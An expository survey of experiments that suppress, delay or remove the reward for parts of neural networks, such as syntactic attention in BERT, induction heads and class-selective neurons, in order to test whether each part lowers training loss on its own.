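In the best-known experiment of this kind, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer masked language model. The model receives text with 15 per cent of the tokens hidden and predicts them from the words on both sides.

Some heads in these models attend mainly between words with a particular grammatical relation. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might link "nests" to its adjective "ugly" and another might link it to the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they compare the attention with a grammatical analysis in which almost every word has a parent, the word it modifies or depends on:

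1. For each word and each head, they find the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction.
2. For each type of relation, such as adjective to noun, they pick the head whose links most often identify the parent correctly.
3. They calculate the share of all words whose parent these chosen heads identify. This is the unlabeled attachment score.

They measure grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

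In ordinary training, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score jumped at the start of this drop, and the BLiMP score began to rise sharply later in the drop. This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. But across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with higher attachment scores had neither a lower loss nor better grammar. Finding out whether the attention mattered required an intervention.

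The penalty adds up a score for every pair of grammatically linked words $i$ and $j$:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \max_h A^{h}_{ij} + \max_h A^{h}_{ji},$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$ in head $h$, and the maximum covers all heads in all layers. If one head stops linking two words and another takes over, the penalty shifts to the new head. Chen and colleagues multiplied the sum by $\lambda = 0.001$ in the runs that suppressed the attention for a limited time. This looks tiny, but a passage of 512 tokens contains several hundred such pairs and each can score up to 2, so as the formula is written the penalty can exceed half a nat.

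### Grammar and loss under the penalty

The table gives averages over three runs for each condition.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

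When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, the model never showed the sudden rise in grammatical ability. Its BLiMP score did not improve between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, even though its loss fell by 0.26 nats, slightly more than in ordinary training. So the penalty did not simply slow all learning. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. "Necessary" is a little strong, since the suppressed models still scored well above chance. The standard errors on the later BLiMP scores are also large (0.05 for both the suppressed and the ordinary models).

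As in the toy models, this failure is evidence of dependence, not of stand-alone value. The promoted runs are more relevant to stand-alone value, because promoting the attention lowered the loss early in training. Perhaps a link from "nests" to "ugly" helps to predict a hidden word before the model can use grammar in more complex ways. But the components that use the attention were learning at the same time, and the early gain may have depended on them. Chen and colleagues did not identify these components, so nobody could withhold them to check.

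The penalty term can also raise the loss for reasons unrelated to missing grammar. The models trained to promote syntactic attention had plenty of it and scored normally on BLiMP, but their loss was the highest of all, 0.62 nats above ordinary training at both checkpoints. Some of the rise in loss under suppression may likewise come from forcing attention into an unhelpful pattern.

### Controls for the penalty

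Grammatically linked words are often close together, so a penalty on attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. The penalty may therefore have weakened heads that attend to the previous token, and anything that depended on those heads. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause could be something strongly associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself.

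A matched penalty on pairs of words that are equally far apart but have no grammatical link would help to separate the two explanations, with $\lambda$ adjusted so that it removes as much attention as the original. If the model fails to learn grammar only under the original penalty, the grammatical links matter. If it fails under both, it probably needed attention to nearby words.

*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) used controls of this kind in small transformers trained on an induction task. A mode is a direction in which many weights move together, calculated from the recorded updates of a whole training run. Suppressing the leading modes during training lowered accuracy on held-out examples, while controls matched for energy (the amount of weight movement) and for weight tensor did not, so interference with training in general probably didn't cause the drop. However, a mode can combine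 weights from several heads, so the experiment doesn't identify which part of the induction circuit was missing.

The researcher also has to check that the part is absent, because a network may be able to lower the penalized measurement while keeping the function. If ten heads each give a linked word a weight of 0.1 and process it in the same way, together they pass on as much information as one head with a weight of 1. Yet the maximum in the penalty is ten times smaller, and the attachment score may miss the link because each head attends more strongly to other words. Information can also reach a word in two steps, through a third word that has already collected it. Training a simple classifier to identify each word's parent from the suppressed model's residual stream would be a more reliable check. If the classifier still succeeds, the penalty has changed how the information travels without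 removing it.

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) intervenes on heads that attend from verbs to their subjects and measures how they affect next-word predictions. This tests whether a trained model uses these heads, but not whether it needed them to learn.

### Releasing the part at different times

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the loss changed suddenly at around step 6,000, well before it usually does. For a short time, the suppressed model was better than both the ordinary and the promoted models. The researchers infer that it had found an alternative strategy, which seems to rely on distant context. The suppressed model first became better at predicting hidden words in long passages, and then in progressively shorter ones.

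This led them to suppress the attention only briefly, in the hope of getting the benefits of both strategies. The results depended on when they removed the penalty:

- After about 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner than in ordinary training and its rise was larger.
- During the change at around 6,000 steps, removing the penalty produced the worst models on every measure.
- After that change, the sharp rise in syntactic attention no longer occurred, although the models were better than those released during it.

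At 100,000 steps, models with 3,000 steps of suppression had a loss of 1.75, compared with 1.77 for ordinary training. The difference is statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues describe it as an improvement in model quality. But they chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss among the release times they tried, which biases the comparison in favour of suppression. By 300,000 steps both losses were 1.55, so at best brief suppression made training faster for a while. The predictions of a model with suppression and an ordinary one still differed more than those of two ordinary runs usually do, so a network can reach the same loss in a different way.

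Models released from suppression later also have less time to recover before a fixed checkpoint, so Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison, measuring every model 50,000 steps after its release. They found the same pattern.

Varying the release time provides better evidence of dependence than a single suppressed run. Grammatical ability rose after syntactic attention appeared, whether that attention appeared earlier or later than usual. If the two had separate causes and only tended to occur in that order, shifting one should sometimes have reversed the order. An unintended effect of the penalty could still explain the result if that effect also ended at the release, so varying the release time doesn't replace a matched penalty.

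The toy models do not reproduce the failure to recover. If the researcher holds $a$ at zero in the product model and then releases it, $a$ reaches 0.5 about 4.75 units of time later, however long the suppression lasted, compared with 4.06 in a free run. That model has no other way to lower the loss, so the circuit can still lower it after the release. In BERT, the alternative strategy may already have improved some of the predictions that syntactic attention would have improved, leaving syntactic attention less able to lower the loss. A part that fails to return could therefore still have lowered the loss on its own at the start of training.

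### Class-selective neurons in the first epoch

A different timing experiment concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class, such as a breed of dog. Earlier studies had found that removing these neurons from the early and middle layers of a trained network did little harm, which made it unclear why they form at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied them in ResNet-50, trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. If $m_1$ is a neuron's average response to its favourite class and $m_0$ its average response to the others, its selectivity is essentially

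$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{m_1 + m_0}.$$

A neuron with average responses of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

Ranadive and colleagues first removed neurons at saved checkpoints. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. Removing random neurons was about equally harmful throughout training, and it was more harmful than removing selective neurons even in the first epochs.

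They then trained new networks with a penalty of 20 times the average selectivity in the early and middle layers, and varied when it applied:

| When the penalty applied | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start, never lifted | Lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From the start, lifted after four epochs | Recovered by epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | About the same |

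The main comparison used five runs each with no penalty, a penalty from the start, and a penalty from epoch 5. Two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, also did worse with the penalty from the start than from epoch 5. At a penalty strength of 1, starting at epoch 0 rather than epoch 5 made little difference, but at strengths of 5 or more, the earlier start was worse.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective neurons are essential in the first epoch and that those in the finished network are left over from it. They suggest that the neurons provide an early shortcut, because later layers can use their crude class information directly before the network has learned anything better. If so, the neurons would lower the loss on their own early in training but not later.

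The second row of the table weakens the claim that the first epoch is essential, because a network trained with the penalty during that epoch still caught up. Together, the three rows suggest that the network needs some time without the penalty, either in the first epoch or after the fourth. The recovered network may have developed selective neurons late, or it may have learned without them. Tracking selectivity after the penalty is removed would show which.

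The penalty itself could also have caused the failure. At a selectivity of 0.3, it adds 6 to the loss, while the classification loss of a network that guesses uniformly is log 1,000, or about 6.9. Early in training, the network may therefore learn mainly to reduce the penalty. The penalty may also disturb training more broadly, because networks penalised from the start predicted a few classes too often in the first epochs, and so did networks trained to be *more* selective, which were no more accurate than ordinary ones. A suitable control would sort the 1,000 classes into random groups and penalise selectivity for those groups equally strongly and from the same point in training. If that penalty did as much harm, the original result would be weak evidence about selectivity for classes.

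### Training with a single induction head

Ablating components throughout training prevents the network from partly evading the suppression, as it can with a penalty. Singh and colleagues trained their small transformer eight times from the same initial weights, each time switching off all but one of its eight second-layer heads at every step. With any one of the heads, the network learned the task almost perfectly, but the phase change came later than in the full network.

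The same heads look much weaker when a researcher isolates them only after ordinary training. Head 2 then gets 75 per cent of the sequences right without the other second-layer heads, and head 5 gets about 65 per cent. Both learned the task when trained alone from the beginning. Isolating a head in a finished network measures what it learned alongside the others, which can be much less than it can learn.

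Head 3, the strongest in the full network, was the first to form there and the fastest to learn alone. Across five sets of initial weights, heads that learned faster alone tended to become stronger in the full network, though the relationship was loose. Head 1 was the second to form in the full network but the third slowest alone, so head 3 may have helped it. When Singh and colleagues left only head 3 and any one other head active, the loss fell almost as early as with all eight.

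One explanation is that later heads develop because they correct the errors that head 3 leaves. If so, they should do especially well on the 1,553 training sequences that head 3 gets wrong by itself. But they did worse on these, which suggests that the sequences are just difficult. Head 5, for instance, got 56 per cent of them right. Other tests gave the explanation some support, and Singh and colleagues leave the question open.

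In seven of the eight runs, head 3 was switched off from the first step onward, and the network still learned the task because another head took over its function. Final accuracy can therefore hide a head's importance, as backups do in a finished network. The delay is some evidence of what head 3 contributes to learning, but these runs also switched off six other heads. Switching off only head 3 would measure its contribution better.

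Like a partner-withheld run, a test of whether the network needs induction at all would have to cover every head that could do the job. The researcher should then measure prefix matching and copying in all the remaining heads. If the capability appears, the suppression failed if one of those heads has become an induction head; otherwise, the network has probably found a different solution. In either case, induction heads could still lower the loss in ordinary training, since a network can learn to do without a part that would have helped it.

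## Changing the data so that a part is no longer rewarded

A network can avoid a penalty on an attention pattern by doing the same job differently. Şahin and colleagues found this when they tried to stop language models from copying. They first added the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the loss. When they measured the score on random sequences, the models still matched and copied in ordinary text. Measuring it on the training text lowered the score, but the heads learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried giving new random weights to every head whose score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

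As long as copying lowers the loss, training tends to bring it back in some form. A counterfactual data ablation removes the reward instead. The researcher changes the data, or the loss on some tokens, so that the circuit no longer improves the predictions that count:

1. Find the training tokens that the circuit helps to predict.
2. Leave them out of the loss, give them less weight, or change the text so that the circuit can't predict them.
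3. Train a new network from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order.
4. Train a control network that loses the same number of tokens, chosen at random.
5. Check that the circuit is missing from the first network but present in the control, then see which of its parts formed anyway.

### Removing the reward in the toy models

In the toy models, the shared term of the loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, represents the circuit's task. Changing the data corresponds to multiplying this term by a weight. The table shows when each part reaches 0.5 if both start at 0.01.

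| Weight of the shared term | Product model, $a$ | Product model, $b$ | Own-use model, $a$ | Own-use model, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | 0.68 | never |
| 1 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 0.62 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

At a weight of zero, A forms only in the own-use model, and it takes exactly as long as it did with $b$ held at 0. The researcher therefore gets the same result as withholding the partner, without having to know how the partner works or interfere with its activations. A weight of 4 speeds up A's growth in both models, so faster growth under a larger reward doesn't show whether A has a use of its own.

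The test works only if the change does not affect the tokens on which A is useful by itself. If the change also removes the own-use term, $a$ stays at 0.01 in both models.

Putting random tokens in the text is a stronger intervention than leaving tokens out of the loss. A network that copies will predict the random tokens wrongly, so training works against the circuit. In the toy models, this is like replacing the shared term with $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab)^2$, which pushes $b$ back down once $a$ has grown.

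### Masking repeated pairs in a billion-parameter model

Şahin and colleagues call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX masks copyable tokens, which are those that complete a pair already seen in the text, by leaving them out of the loss. They make up 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. When "Mrs Dursley" occurs for the second time, for example, HAPAX masks "Dursley". A repeated token still counts towards the loss if it follows a token it hasn't followed before, because an induction circuit could not have predicted it. The masked tokens stay in the text, and the model still uses them as context.

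They trained a normal model and a HAPAX model, each with one billion parameters, for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens. A third model lost the same number of tokens from each text at random positions. To measure copying, they showed the models 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and asked for the last one. These are the results at step 5,000:

| | Normal | Random masking | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
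| Accuracy on repeated random tokens | 93.7% | 93.5% | 13.3% |
| Validation loss on all tokens | 2.67 | 2.70 | 3.76 |

Randomly removing nearly a third of the training signal made almost no difference to copying, so the large drop under HAPAX comes from which tokens it masks rather than how many.

The control run stopped at step 5,000, so it covers the period when copying normally appears but not the later training, when the gap between the HAPAX model and the normal model narrowed. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 86 per cent below the normal model's at step 5,000 but only 66 per cent below it by the end, even though the loss never rewarded exact copying.

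Near-copies of earlier pairs may have provided some of the missing reward. A stricter variant masked these too, which removed 52.5 per cent of the data. The model trained this way had a final accuracy on repeated random tokens 89 per cent below that of the normal model.

### A mask that rewards not copying

Removing tokens from the loss also changes what the network learns from the remaining tokens. Suppose that "Mrs Dursley" has occurred and the current token is "Mrs". If the next token is "Dursley", HAPAX masks it, so any next token that counts toward the loss is something other than "Dursley". The network can therefore lower its loss by finding the earlier "Mrs" and lowering the probability of the token that followed it. This requires the same matching and previous-token information as induction, but induction raises that token's probability.

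The HAPAX model shows signs of having learned not to repeat. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, and they rose suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it took about 1,800 steps. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token that would continue the repetition, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. The HAPAX model also got worse during training at continuing repeated passages from Wikipedia articles. Şahin and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign of a growing incentive not to repeat.

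They suggest that some of the remaining prefix matching comes from tendencies in the initial weights, and their patching between checkpoints supports this. The reward for ruling tokens out could also explain it, and would be enough to keep a matching head in place throughout training.

This is a problem for testing whether a previous-token head lowers the loss on its own. If such heads form under HAPAX, they may be helping later heads avoid copies, so their presence doesn't prove that they lower the loss on their own. A neutral mask would have to depend on the context and not on the token being predicted. It would drop every token that follows a token seen earlier in the text, whether or not copying would have predicted it. With the 2,048-token texts used here, that would probably leave very little to train on, because common words recur so often. It would be more practical with short texts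 or an artificial language.

### Answers that are not in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues designed HAPAX to test whether other kinds of learning from a prompt depend on the sudden appearance of induction heads. They used 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to follow the pattern of five examples instead of copying an answer from one. For instance, it should answer "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".

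Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. A model can then do fairly well by repeating an answer it has just seen. The researchers therefore ran a second test with examples whose answers all differ from the right one.

| Average accuracy | Normal | HAPAX | Stricter variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples chosen freely | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
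| Right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

In the first test, the normal and HAPAX models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. In the second, it did better on 26 of 28. The two models began to improve on these tasks at similar points in training. On extractive tasks, where the answer is always in the prompt, HAPAX did worse on all but one of the tasks with a significant difference.

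The second test favours HAPAX, however, because every answer in the prompt is wrong and HAPAX has trained the model not to repeat things. On judging the sentiment of a text, the HAPAX model's accuracy *rose* from 17.4 to 36.8 per cent when the right answer was missing from the examples. It can't have become better at judging sentiment with less informative examples, so it was probably ruling out the answers it had seen. (The normal model fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent.)

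The tasks with many possible answers are better evidence, because excluding the right answer from the examples hardly affects them. The HAPAX model averaged 6.1 per cent on translating single words, compared with 4.3 for the normal model. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, such as giving the past tense of a verb, it averaged 39.8 per cent, compared with 30.3. Some of this advantage may also come from the HAPAX model making fewer copying errors, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models first needed a burst of strong induction heads.

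The stricter variant is harder to interpret. It named capital cities almost as well as the normal model (29.1 against 29.6 per cent) but scored zero on sentiment and on a test of common sense. The random control was matched to the 31.7 per cent mask, not the 52.5 per cent one, so the stricter variant may have failed these tests simply because it had less data to learn from.

The main results come from one run of each kind. Two more pairs of runs, with other seeds and on different hardware, had 8 and 9 strong prefix-matching heads after normal training and 1 and 2 under HAPAX. The differences are large, but three pairs are fewer than the five suggested above for a claim about direction. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also differed in the same direction. HAPAX scored 25.2 per cent with freely chosen examples, and the normal model scored 23.0. More runs would take a lot of computing,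 since each one-billion-parameter model took about 576 hours of graphics-processor time.

### Weighting tokens by their effect on the heads

HAPAX needs a rule for finding the tokens that a circuit predicts, and there may be no such rule for a circuit that nobody understands well. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead select tokens by measuring how sensitive the parts of a trained network are to them.

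They sample many settings of the weights close to the trained ones. For each setting, $\phi_C$ is the rise in the average loss due to changes in head $C$ alone, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$. The *susceptibility* of the head to that token is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\bigr).$$

A head's susceptibility to a token estimates how much more or less freely the head's weights could vary if the token became slightly more common in the training data. These numbers form a matrix $\chi$, with one row for each head and one column for each token. A small change $dh$ in the data then shifts the heads by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. To get a desired shift, Wang and Murfet solve for the smallest change in the data that produces it, $dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$, where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$.

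Their network has two layers of eight heads, no feed-forward layers and 3 million parameters. One pattern in its matrix, the second principal component, links the induction circuit to repeated pairs of tokens. To promote or suppress the circuit, the calculation therefore reduces to weighting tokens by their score on this component. Tokens with a score below −2, mostly repeated pairs, get a new weight in the loss, those above 0 keep a weight of 1, and those between get something in between. Wang and Murfet trained four networks for each of four weights:

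- With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form.
- With a weight of 1, which is normal training, there was usually one induction head and sometimes two.
- With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads formed earlier and matched more strongly, and with 4 there were often three.

The scores of the previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. The training data was ordinary text, so these heads could have lowered the loss on their own, for example by helping to predict "pepper" after "salt and". If this benefit had been large enough, they should have formed at a weight of 0, as $a$ does in the own-use model. In this small network, most of their growth seems to have depended on the reward for induction.

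That conclusion is tentative. The mask may also have removed tokens that a previous-token head predicts alone. None of the four settings removed the same amount of loss at random, so this experiment lacks a control like the one for HAPAX. A weight of 0 also changed the response to other patterns, including parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The change for word endings is a particular concern because a previous-token head could easily help with them.

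The network trained with a weight of 0 had the highest loss on the original text. Most of the networks' losses diverged at about the time the circuit normally forms, as one would expect if the circuit matters. The networks with weights of 2 and 4 also ended with a higher loss than the normal network, so forming more induction heads earlier did not improve prediction overall.

Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the network. To reduce this, the researchers measured only enough text for 4,000 training steps and reused it for up to 20,000. HAPAX only requires searching for earlier pairs, so patterning makes sense mainly where no such rule exists.

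A second experiment shows that a data change can succeed for an unexpected reason. The networks had to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested, but the training data also fitted a simpler rule, that opening and closing parentheses are equally numerous. Wang and Murfet added strings with almost equal numbers of each, so that the simpler rule would require more precisely set weights. Instead, both rules came to require less precision, and the drop was larger for nesting. The networks still shifted towards nesting. On strings that distinguish the two rules, average accuracy over 100 networks rose from 0.310 to 0.497. Wang and Murfet suspect that their prediction failed because the data change was too large for the equation behind it, which assumes small changes. Judged by accuracy alone, their original explanation would have seemed correct.

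### Tokens that serve several mechanisms

A change to the data affects every mechanism that learns from the same tokens. In a text that mentions salt and pepper twice, HAPAX masks the second "pepper", a token that rewards both the induction circuit and a previous-token head working alone. Each time a multi-token name recurs, HAPAX also masks the end of the name, which reduces the reward for combining its tokens into one word.

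HAPAX affects common phrases the most. In a text of 2,048 tokens, "of the" may occur ten times, and HAPAX masks "the" in the last nine. This removes most of the training signal for predicting "the" after "of", even though that prediction doesn't require attention to earlier text. The random control leaves about two thirds of these cases unmasked, so it isn't a close match. A closer control would mask the same pairs as often as HAPAX does, but choose which occurrences to mask regardless of whether they are repeats. This could work for moderately common pairs, but hardly for "of the", because nearly every occurrence in a long text is a repeat.

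The average loss on the remaining tokens is a poor check for this kind of damage. Where copying could not help, the HAPAX model had a lower loss than the normal model at both positions used in the token-loss difference. HAPAX averages the loss over fewer tokens, so each remaining one has about 1.46 times its usual influence on a step. The model also benefits from being able to rule out copies when it predicts these tokens. These two benefits could hide a higher loss on a smaller group, such as the first "pepper" after "salt and". Comparing HAPAX with the random control on that group alone would show whether the mask had damaged the previous-token head's own use.

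Such a mask also cannot separate the parts of one circuit, because it removes the reward for previous-token attention, matching and copying at once. If all three fail to form, any of them might still have lowered the loss on the masked tokens on its own. In the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, copying labels with evenly spread attention lowered the loss on its own, and a mask on those tokens would have removed that benefit too. Clamping one part while changing the data would help narrow down which parts are useful alone.

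### How much repetition the circuit needs

A researcher can also vary the reward instead of removing it, and see at what level the circuit stops forming. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) did this with two-layer models of 50 million parameters.

With natural text, they changed the share of passages that contain a repeated pair of tokens while keeping the length and number of passages in each step constant. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and end higher. Induction heads did not form when only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair. The amount of repetition had no significant effect on when induction heads began to form (p = 0.12), although the estimate was for a later start with less repetition. We would expect a delay under the product model, since halving the reward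 doubles the time its parts take to grow.

Keeping the length constant is essential. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of steps before induction heads emerge is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of passages in a step and $C$ is their length in tokens. If someone removed repeated sentences and so cut the passages to half their length, the heads would appear about 1.5 times as many steps later for that reason alone.

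They then generated text from the statistics of natural pairs and controlled two properties. The *frequency* is how often the current token has already occurred with something after it, which gives the circuit a chance to copy. The *reliability* is how often the same token follows again, so that copying gives the right answer. They trained 60 models with different combinations. According to the curve they fitted, the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of about one half when

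$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 0.01 this is a reliability of 0.89, and at a frequency of 0.9 it is 0.16.

Reliability matters more than the number of successful copies. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the numbers reversed, even though copying gives the right answer for 9 per cent of tokens in both cases. This is because copying lowers the loss more in the first case. Suppose the copied token would otherwise have a probability of 0.01, and a perfect circuit raises it to match the reliability. The average loss then falls by 0.38 nats per token in the first case and by 0.13 in the second. If the token already has a probability of 0.1 from ordinary pair statistics, the circuit does not lower the loss in the second case.

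The last experiment raises the possibility that the circuit grows out of something else. Aoyama and colleagues made artificial languages with 10,000 tokens, and in some of them a token had no influence on the next one apart from the added repetitions. In these languages, prefix-matching scores stayed low even with a frequency and a reliability of 0.9. A finished induction circuit would have lowered the loss a great deal, but it didn't form.

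Perhaps some part of the circuit has a use of its own, and networks normally develop it while learning which tokens tend to follow each other, then reuse it for induction. But predicting the next token from the current one requires no attention heads, so it isn't clear which part this learning would help develop. Some of these models also showed partly induction-like behaviour on other measures, and may have learned to copy with a different attention pattern.

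### Removing parallel phrases

Patterns other than exact repetition could also teach a model to learn from its context. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024, not the group that studied BERT) looked for pairs of phrases that follow a similar template. One example, from a medical text, pairs "mortality rates again in 2015" with the later phrase "infant mortality in 2013".

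To find such pairs automatically, they take a trained language model, update it with one gradient step on the earlier phrase, and see how much better it predicts the end of the later one. If $c$ is the beginning of the later phrase and $x$ its last token, the strength of the connection is

$$\alpha = \log p(x \mid c;\, w') - \log p(x \mid c;\, w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights before the step and $w'$ for those after it. Testing each pair separately would take too long, so they update on a batch of earlier phrases at a time. They then replace the last token of the later phrase with a random one wherever the connection is strongest.

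The researchers continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. Accuracy on nine tasks with examples in the prompt fell by 51 per cent relative to models that continued on the original text. Replacing the same number of tokens at random lowered accuracy by only 2 per cent. The effect remained when they left out exact repetitions and long-range dependencies, so it does not come only from the tokens that HAPAX would mask.

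These experiments test how a model keeps an ability rather than how it first acquires one, because GPT-2 could already learn from examples when the extra training began. Chen and colleagues would have preferred to train from scratch but could not afford it. They chose random replacements because skipping the tokens would have left the existing ability intact. The altered text therefore taught the models that parallel phrases are misleading, and the drop may reflect that lesson more than a lack of reward.

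The random control has a related weakness, because tokens at the end of parallel phrases are probably easier to predict from the context than tokens at random positions. Replacing them therefore does more to discourage the use of context in general. A stricter control would replace tokens that are equally predictable from the context but have no parallel phrase. Because one gradient step changes all the weights, $\alpha$ will also be high for any two phrases that share any mechanism. The method is good for finding influential data, but it can't connect the result to a particular part of a circuit.

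### A useful solution that delays the circuit

A part may lower the loss on its own without helping the rest of its circuit to form. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a likely example by removing the data that made an early solution useful.

They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before it. Most chains had two or three states. Every sequence had its own random transition probabilities, so the network had to work them out from the context. There are two ways to use the context:

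- It can count how often each state has occurred (unigrams). If state 1 makes up 70 per cent of the sequence, it predicts state 1 with a probability of about 0.7.
- It can count what has followed the current state (bigrams). If the current state is 2, and state 1 has followed it in 9 of 10 cases, the best estimate is $(9+1)/(10+2)$, or 0.83.

The second method is correct. It requires a version of the induction circuit in which the second layer attends to everything that followed earlier copies of the current state. The networks learned unigrams first, which lowered the loss quickly. The loss then plateaued for a long time before the networks suddenly switched to bigrams. One-layer networks never switched to bigrams.

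Unigrams lowered the loss, but they seem to have delayed the bigram circuit that replaced them. Edelman and colleagues tested whether learning unigrams helps networks learn bigrams by training on chains where unigrams are uninformative. A two-state chain has this property if both states have the same probability of switching to the other, because the sequence then visits them equally often. Networks trained on these chains learned bigrams much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

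A simplified model with two sets of weights suggests why. The first set determines how far back the first layer looks, and the second determines how the second layer matches states. When training starts from uniform weights, the first gradient step moves the second layer towards correct matching, but it pushes the first layer mainly towards the *current* position, which is needed for unigram counting, rather than the previous one. The previous position gets the largest weight only at the second step, when the second layer has partly learned to match states. If unigrams are uninformative, the strong initial push towards the current position is missing.

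So the first layer gets an immediate benefit from attending to the wrong place. The own-use model can't represent this, because its extra reward pulls $a$ towards the value the circuit needs. When a part has its own use, a researcher also has to check whether the weights that serve that use are compatible with the circuit.

The simplified model has little or no unigram phase, so it doesn't fully reproduce the plateau, and Edelman and colleagues say only that unigrams may delay the final solution. Giving both states the same switching probability makes unigrams uninformative, but it also leaves one number to estimate per sequence instead of two, and every transition provides information about that number. This clearer signal could partly explain the faster learning. A fairer comparison would use two sets of chains, with unigrams informative in only one, on which bigram counting lowers the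 loss by the same amount relative to uniform guessing.

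## Checking the methods on cases where the answer is known

In a language model, nobody knows in advance whether a part lowered the loss on its own, so researchers can't count how often a method gets this right. They can do so on tasks with a known structure, such as parity and staircase functions. These two are particularly suitable because real networks can learn both, and their smallest versions have the same losses as the two toy models.

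### Parity and staircase functions

In sparse parity, the input is a string of $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The label is the product of $k$ of the bits, such as $x_1x_2x_3$, and the network has to learn which bits these are. If any one of them is missing, the others don't help predict the label.

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) defines functions for which knowing only some of the bits does lower the loss, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. Every term with two or more bits contains another term with one bit fewer, so the function can be learned one bit at a time. The table shows the lowest possible loss (half the mean squared error) for a network that can use only some of the bits.

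| Bits the network can use | Parity $x_1x_2x_3$ | Staircase $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

In the staircase, each addition lowers the loss given the earlier ones, but not every part lowers it on its own, since $x_2$ is useless without $x_1$. The claim that every stage must lower the loss is therefore true of the staircase only if each part is tested with the earlier ones in place. In parity, only the last bit added lowers the loss.

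With two bits, the losses match the toy models exactly. For $x_1x_2$, the loss is 0 with both bits and 0.5 with either bit alone or neither, as in the finished product model. For $x_1 + x_1x_2$, the loss is 0 with both bits, 0.5 with only $x_1$, and 1.0 with only $x_2$ or neither, as in the finished own-use model.

These functions can also expose a bad ablation. Suppose a network computes $x_1 + x_1x_2$ perfectly, and a researcher hides bits from it by overwriting them:

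| Bits kept | Lowest possible loss | Hidden bits set to $+1$ | Hidden bits copied from a random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $x_2$ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent stand-alone value of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Apparent stand-alone value of $x_2$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

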